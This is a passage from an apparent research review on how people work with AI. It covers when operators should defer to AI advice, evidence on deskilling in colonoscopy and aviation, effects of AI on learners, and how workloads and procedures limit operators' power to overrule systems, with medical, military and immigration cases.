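The physicians kept 31 correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they did not adopt 61 of the AI's correct answers and abandoned six others that they had also given at first. Always following the AI would have lost 48 correct first answers and corrected 171 wrong ones.

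*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). One task, described in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), was to spot fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time. People with the AI were right 69% of the time and people alone 55%, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026).

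*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises results showing that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, few of which were in the earlier set. As in the earlier set, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the second result. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked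 only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because researchers know which was better only after the experiment, while a hospital has to choose in advance. When a person and an AI are almost equally good, the one that does better in a small experiment may have done so by luck. This makes combinations look somewhat worse than they are, although it is unlikely to explain large gaps like the one in the dermatology experiment.

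Trials of physicians with newer language models give similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations the AI had given them.

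### What people can add

Operators could be more accurate than the AI alone if they judged well when to defer to it. In the dermatology experiment, the physician, the AI or both were right in 692 of the 736 decisions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 94%, compared with 87.5% for the AI alone. Nobody could choose perfectly, but always deferring to the AI rules out any of this possible gain of 6.5 percentage points.

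Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added every recommendation from the assistant to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's advice. This shows that the physicians and the AI made different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AIs, because their errors partly cancelled out. These results favour keeping people involved, but mainly when their judgement stays independent enough to differ from the AI's.

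People can also contribute information that the system doesn't have. At work, physicians often have a patient history or physical examination to add, but in the dermatology experiment they and the AI worked from the same written question. In the earlier illustration, only 13 of the 8,824 X-rays that the software left unmarked showed a tumour. A radiologist might know that the patient's last film was clear and see a new shadow. If such a shadow is 100 times as common among unmarked patients with a tumour as among those without one, the odds of a tumour rise from 13:8,811 to 1,300:8,811, a probability of about 13%. Ordering a scan now makes sense, even though the software is nearly always right about unmarked films.

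Deferring to a system can be the right general policy and still be wrong in a particular case. An operator who overrides a better system needs a specific reason, such as a fact the system did not receive or a known weakness in how it handles that type of case. Feeling more experienced is a poor reason, because it applies equally to cases where the system is right.

Feedback may help operators learn which of an AI's explanations to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. It found tentative evidence that humans and AI performed better together in experiments that told participants whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants received this feedback and worse results when they didn't. These comparisons were between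 different studies, so other differences between them may explain the results. Feedback is harder to provide at work, where a radiologist may learn about a missed tumour a year later or never.

Deferring also fails when the AI's advice is incomplete. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, and found that following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an important test. A physician may miss an omission even after checking every statement in the answer. However, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models.

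### What incident databases show

Experiments can show how people respond to wrong advice, but researchers usually choose how often the advice is wrong. Incident reports show what happens outside the laboratory. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) examines 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Three language models classified each report, and an incident counted as over-reliance only if all three gave it that label. The number of over-reliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade.

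Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models to look for cases where people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. One example in their paper is a court filing in which lawyers cited six cases that a language model had invented. Calling this over-reliance is easy to justify because the lawyers could have looked the cases up. Other incidents are harder to classify, because almost any check looks inadequate once something has gone wrong, and a report rarely establishes what the person would have decided without the AI. The definition covers members of the public as well as trained operators.

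The database cannot show how often operators follow wrong advice, because it leaves out the millions of decisions that went well and the errors that somebody caught in time. Visible failures, such as fake citations in a court filing, are more likely to attract attention than a tumour that a radiologist missed after software marked the film as normal. A rise in reports may mean that over-reliance is increasing, that more people use AI, or that journalists are covering it more. Requiring three models to agree makes false positives less likely but may exclude real cases that are hard to judge.

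Detailed accounts of single accidents can show more about causes. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot, an American missile defence system, killed three people. Failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of favouring the automated settings. Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

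### The disputed case of the Minab school strike

A more recent military case is harder to classify because the main facts are still in dispute. During the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, it reportedly gave senior commanders information for their decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

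One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

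The three alleged causes would lead to different classifications. Outdated intelligence can mislead people whether or not they use AI. If a warning reached the officers who approved the strike and they trusted the system's recommendation instead, they made a commission error. If the warning never reached them, the failure was in how the military passed on information. To establish over-reliance, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what evidence the officers had, and whether they would probably have made a better decision without the system.

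Palantir's statement does not settle this question, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended. A fast system can also contribute to an error without recommending anything wrong, if it produces more targets than people have time to check. The press reports also need caution. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably incorrect in saying that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Over-reliance remains an allegation until investigators publish evidence about the decision in Minab.

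## Do people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when they work with AI?

Following a wrong recommendation leads to one bad decision, but an operator who has lost skill does worse whenever the AI is off, and nobody may notice while it is on. To detect such a loss, researchers have to measure how well people do the task alone before and after a period of working with AI. They have rarely done this with experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, which followed Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 tested the same question with a different design and found no clear loss.

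### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

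*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed such software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

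Before the change, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the change.

The doctors did not choose when to use AI, because their centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, for which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The deskilling study looked at patients who came for diagnostic examinations instead of screening, and whether they had AI also depended on the day. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later group without AI. But even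 perfect randomisation by day would make patients with and without AI comparable only within the same months. The main result compares different months, and whether a patient came in October or February was not random.

In the later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, about three percentage points more than without AI in the same months but three points less than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, randomised trials comparing doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the control groups perform worse than doctors did before AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI. A simpler explanation that also fits the figures is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to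 find, which would lower the rate both with and without AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

Several critics doubt that AI alone caused the change, among them Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The most obvious alternative is that the patients changed. The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and across both periods the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. But for age alone to lower the rate by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would need to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The later group also included more men, which should have raised the rate slightly, because men had adenomas more often.

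Differences that the researchers could not measure are harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who would otherwise have waited longer may have been less urgent cases. The records lack a reason for the examination for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for any difference in urgency. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could also have affected the results, since the study compared one autumn with the following winter.

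The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the colon while pulling the camera back out. Zhou considers this an important gap, because withdrawal time can strongly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. If the doctors had started withdrawing the camera faster, they would have found fewer adenomas even with no loss of skill.

With only 19 doctors, a few can strongly affect the result. Most had lower rates after the change and four had higher ones, but few performed enough examinations for their individual rates to be reliable. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's fall is small enough that it could be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Regression to the mean may explain this, since an unusually good three months is partly luck and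 a more ordinary three months tends to follow. It explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not select the four centres for unusually high rates.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a further criticism, that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, again by about a fifth, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The criticism is stronger for advanced adenomas, the growths of most concern, which the doctors found at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They also found slightly more cancers after the change, eight compared with six. These numbers are small, with fewer than 100 advanced adenomas in the whole study, so a moderate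 decline could have gone unnoticed. If the pattern is real, the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

In their published reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and write that clinical studies must now determine "whether this effect is genuine".

### No clear loss in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that the researchers planned in advance. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the trial, seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed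 more. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. More than half of the improvement in the less experienced group's overall rate remained, mostly because two doctors with above-average rates performed about half of the group's examinations in the last phase, compared with about a quarter in the first. In a model that accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were practically unchanged (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

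For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a baseline of 28.3%, that interval covers a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial found no sign of a large loss, but its results are consistent with one nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The two studies also measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the system. Their detection did not improve with it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who pays little attention to the AI has no reason to search less carefully. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under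 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those.

Ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they should have improved in that time. The trial had no group that never used AI, so we can't tell how good they would have become without it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors continued to work both with and without it, as in Poland. The researchers compared 4,712 examinations, matched so that the patients in the two kinds of room were similar. Detection without AI improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and showed no significant change among the others. This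 counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI necessarily makes doctors worse, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that skills can change for many reasons over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

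*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in those rooms. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But an invasive cancer is generally harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so such a large difference could also mean that the patients still differed despite the matching. If the letter is right, a hospital that monitors only the adenoma detection rate could see a stable figure while its doctors miss more cancers.

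### Lost ability or less effort?

Even if the fall in Poland was real and not caused by differences between the patients, the doctors may not have become less able to recognise an adenoma. They had decades of experience, and in the second period they still performed almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI. It would be surprising if a few months of reduced practice had reduced their skill by a fifth.

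A change in effort or attention could happen much faster than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. In another experiment they cite, on mammography, readers detected less when they expected AI support. These readers seem to have looked less carefully because they counted on the AI to catch what they missed, not because they had lost any knowledge.

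Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two other doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, describe how this might work in colonoscopy. Doctors begin to wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the colon systematically. A doctor who keeps this habit when working without AI will miss adenomas they would recognise immediately if someone pointed them out. A missed adenoma is a problem for the patient whatever the cause, but a reminder may be enough to correct a habit, while a lost ability requires retraining.

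Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and shift their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on bringing hidden parts of the colon into view or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study gives little support to the idea that other parts of the work benefit, since it reports no part that the doctors did better after the change.

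Doctors may also need time to adjust when they switch between two ways of working. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, but that allowed for only about 20 per doctor on average. A longer study could separate these possibilities by following the same doctors for several weeks after the AI is switched off. Lapses in attention or trouble adjusting should fade quickly, while lost ability should return slowly and only with practice. Asking the doctors to find adenomas in a fixed set of recorded videos would also remove any effect of changes in the mix of patients.

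### What pilots retain

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than doctors have, and their experience suggests that some skills survive better than others. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept most of their manual control skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that their cognitive skills had suffered more, including their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Such a pilot might still steer an aircraft smoothly after the automation fails but be slow to work out what has failed.

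This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators' manual control to deteriorate after long periods of only watching. But practice affects manual flying too. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. A veteran who has rarely flown by hand lately may therefore do worse than a junior colleague who does so regularly. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found a link between manual handling and recent flying.

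The results are compatible, because pilots can retain most of a skill and still differ according to how much they have practised it. But neither Haslbeck and Hoermann nor Ebbatson assigned practice at random. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had little effect.

The result about cognitive skills is the more worrying one for medicine. An endoscopist needs manual skill to guide the camera, but recognising an adenoma takes perception and judgement, which make up nearly all of a radiologist's work. AI also assists with this part of the task. If doctors lose skills the way pilots do, a hospital that judges its endoscopists by how smoothly they handle the instrument could overlook the skills most at risk.

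### How unused skills decay

Research on skill decay supports the distinction between manual and cognitive skills. According to Gan and Gan's summary of a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. In safety-critical professions, retention also depends on how well people first learned the skill, how complex the task is and whether they have had refresher training.

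These findings apply only loosely to decision support, because they concern people who have stopped performing a task, while a radiologist who uses AI still gets some practice from every film. Two radiologists who use the same software and read the same number of cases could lose skill at very different rates if one searches the whole film and the other looks only at the marked areas.

Experience with older tools is also mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a study of satellite navigation found that habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a driver who follows spoken directions hardly needs to think about the route. This comparison suggests that the risk is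 greatest when a system takes over the judgement itself, but it is weak evidence because the studies covered different skills in different groups of people.

### Learning while AI does the work

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling, because researchers can give AI to a random half of a group of beginners, then test everyone without it. Random assignment removes most of the uncertainty about cause that affects the colonoscopy studies. But most of these experiments last hours or weeks, and few involve people training for a profession.

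The problem is older than current AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites research by Beane (2019) on robotic surgery. The robot gave the senior surgeon at the console control of the whole operation, so surgeons needed less help from trainees. The trainees lost practice as a result, though nobody had decided to train them less. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own.

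In the best-known experiment on programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 17 percentage points lower on a later quiz than those without one. Yao notes that the result depended on how they used the assistant. Developers who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

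AI can also affect how long people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a series of randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and so deprives them of the experience of working through a difficulty. The effect looks more like a change in willingness to make an effort, since it appeared after brief use, too soon for a skill built up over years to decay. Over a long training, though, people who give up early also practise less, so they could end up less skilled.

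In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this link with logic puzzles. They gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order using a set of clues. The participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to simulated AI, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The deduction was smaller for one group than for another, to encourage different amounts of use.

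All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and last rounds, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between no help and cheap help met only a lenient statistical standard (p < 0.10 in a one-sided test). In the last round the three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

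In the experiment's last round, participants who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, perhaps because people who find puzzles difficult ask for more help. Participants improved more if they had spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes and then asks three times may therefore learn more than someone who asks once at the start. The relationship between time alone and improvement is also a correlation, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

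Another of Wu and colleagues' findings may matter more to people who supervise trainees. When the researchers used second-round performance to predict third-round performance, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who had not. A supervisor who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work would also overestimate the trainee.

Field evidence on beginners at work is thinner. In interviews about junior software developers for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI had already answered. Senior developers therefore lose many chances to notice gaps in juniors' knowledge. The interviews record impressions, and people are often poor judges of how much they have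 learned. Experienced staff may stop learning too. Yao cites a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

### When AI helps people learn

Whether learners gain skill depends a lot on whether the system gives them an answer or helps them find one. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in high-school mathematics, in an experiment that Yao describes. Access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades in exams without AI by 17%. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints, also raised practice grades. The hints prevented the harm to exam grades but produced no clear improvement in them.

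Other studies report gains in skill. Yao cites a system that improved students' skills by giving them feedback instead of answers, and AI trainers that improved learning in a strategic board game. Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think about every move, and tournaments forbid its use. By contrast, decision support in a hospital proposes the judgement that the doctor is supposed to make, and it is available when the doctor's performance counts.

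People can also learn from what decision support points out. In one call centre, workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they received it. Some of this improvement may have come from a few more months of experience in the job.

The most encouraging evidence in medicine comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared three endoscopists who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, each over at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 independent examinations each, all done without AI, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, more often (12.5% compared with 7.1%).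 The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the colon more thoroughly. They did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI prevents beginners from learning to search. But the study used existing records and did not randomly assign the six doctors to their training. With 6,000 patients, the researchers could measure the difference between the two groups of doctors precisely, but they could not tell whether the training caused it. One unusually careful doctor in a group of three could account for much of the difference.

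People may also use the same tool differently. Yao examined this among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao interprets this to mean that these contests select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. However, the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use, since good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt.

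Autor and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in an experiment with practising patent lawyers. They gave some of the lawyers access to AI for three months, then set a task without it. The senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their results were more often either good or poor. The researchers think that AI helped some juniors learn faster and did the work for others. A law firm that looked only at the average could therefore miss the trainees who had fallen behind.

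## When does deference cost operators their autonomy?

Operators can lose control of their work even if they keep all their skills. Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays as well as ever, but her hospital allows about two minutes per film and requires a written explanation whenever she rejects the software's result. She is formally allowed to overrule the software, but she rarely has enough time to do so.

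### Authenticity, agency and competence

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act accordingly. In their account, it involves authenticity, which means that people's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or deception, and agency, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both rest on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation.

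For the radiologist, authenticity concerns the standards she applies. She may order a scan for any doubtful shadow because she thinks a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a year of using the software makes her more tolerant of doubtful shadows without her noticing, her decisions may no longer reflect that view. Influence alone doesn't make a standard inauthentic, since teachers and guidelines shaped her old one too. A reasonable test is whether she would accept the new standard if she knew how she came to hold it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) suggests that such shifts could spread through an organisation, as language models' explanations influence what colleagues regard as normal practice.

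An operator's agency depends on whether she may overrule the software, has time to do so and can do it without punishment. Her competence includes being able to recognise when the software is wrong. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that competence can suffer before any skill fades. During an MRI scan, a radiologist can see that a patient is not holding their breath and pause the scan. AI systems rarely give such warnings, so a wrong "Normal" label looks the same as a correct one, and the radiologist can't tell when to stop routinely accepting labels and start questioning them.

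Researchers do not agree on how to define autonomy for people who work with AI, which makes it hard to measure. Much of the evidence comes from operators' own accounts of their work.

### Delegating by choice

Handing a task to a machine can be an autonomous decision. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who becomes less able to write code alone but produces better software with an AI assistant. The programmer loses autonomy in one task but gains it in pursuing a larger goal. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing control over their judgements or values.

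The rate at which an operator accepts recommendations doesn't show whether she has lost her autonomy. A radiologist who accepts 99% of the software's results may have studied its record and decided to save her effort for difficult films. Another may accept 99% because she has no time to check them. The difference is whether each could, in practice, disagree with the software if she saw a reason to.

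*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 professionals at a North American hospital group that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. Even sceptical staff thought it rational to trust the software in routine cases. But a senior oncologist still relied on their own judgement for a patient with unusual anatomy, ignoring the software's plan because it seemed to miss the patient's circumstances.

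An operator can also lose autonomy gradually through choices she makes freely. She may have good reasons each time she delegates a task, and find years later that she can no longer do it herself.

### How the power to disagree shrinks

A right to override is only nominal if the operator lacks the time, evidence or skill to use it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight, even if nothing can proceed without their approval.

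Time is the simplest constraint. The number of recommendations an operator can reject in a day is at most

(working time − cases × time to accept) / (time to reject − time to accept).

Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to accept the software's result on an X-ray and ten to reject it, because she then has to compare older films and write an explanation. Accepting the results on 200 films would take 400 minutes of a 480-minute day. Each rejection adds eight minutes, so she has time for 10. If 198 of the patients are healthy and the false-alarm rate is 11%, the figure Bernstein and colleagues quote, the software wrongly flags about 22 of them. Even if she recognised every false alarm, she would have time to reject fewer than half of them. At 240 films a day, she wouldn't have time to reject any.

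When AI saves time, employers may raise the workload, which makes it harder for operators to work without the AI. In the radiation study, planning became 15% faster. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs treatment plans, told Ehsan and colleagues that she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the software disappeared.

Targets can leave staff even less room for judgment if managers assume that they will follow the advice. The American insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long patients will need rehabilitation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a STAT investigation, which reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an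 average, an employee could approve a longer stay for one patient only by shortening others.

UnitedHealth calls the tool a guide and told Healthcare Dive that the company doesn't use it for coverage decisions. The lawsuit had survived a major challenge by late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), but the allegations remain unproven. If STAT's account of the target is right, the target would limit employees' freedom to disagree with the algorithm even if the company never formally required them to follow it.

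Procedures can also make disagreeing with a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses an algorithm called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Lawyers supporting a complaint by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

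The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject, according to a statement reproduced by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. But a heavy caseload could still discourage rejections, because they take more work. Similarly, workers in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment objected less when they also had to enter a correction. Asking for reasons does help an organisation find out where its system fails. The Home Office could ask for a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections, although this would slow down every decision. Privacy International's account doesn't show how often officials accept wrong recommendations, so the effect of the rule is unknown.

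Operators who see the evidence only through the system may also have time to disagree with it but no reason to. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines another Home Office tool, which summarises asylum cases and was due to come into use in January 2026. Suppose a summary leaves out a threat that an applicant described. A caseworker who reads only the summary sees a case that looks weak but complete, and has no reason to question it. Access to the original file solves this problem only if caseworkers have time to read it and do so.

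Finally, an operator needs enough skill and confidence to support an objection. Skill can fade or never develop, and a physicist in the radiation study reported self-doubt even when disagreeing with the AI. Requiring written reasons for every override may be especially hard on experts who can see that something is wrong before they can explain why.

### Recruiters who felt in control

People can lose influence over a decision without noticing. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Nearly all said they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and many described AI as a help with minor tasks. But these tasks included writing job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, and summarising what candidates said. The researchers call generative AI an "invisible architect" because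 it shaped both the standards and the evidence before anyone made a decision.

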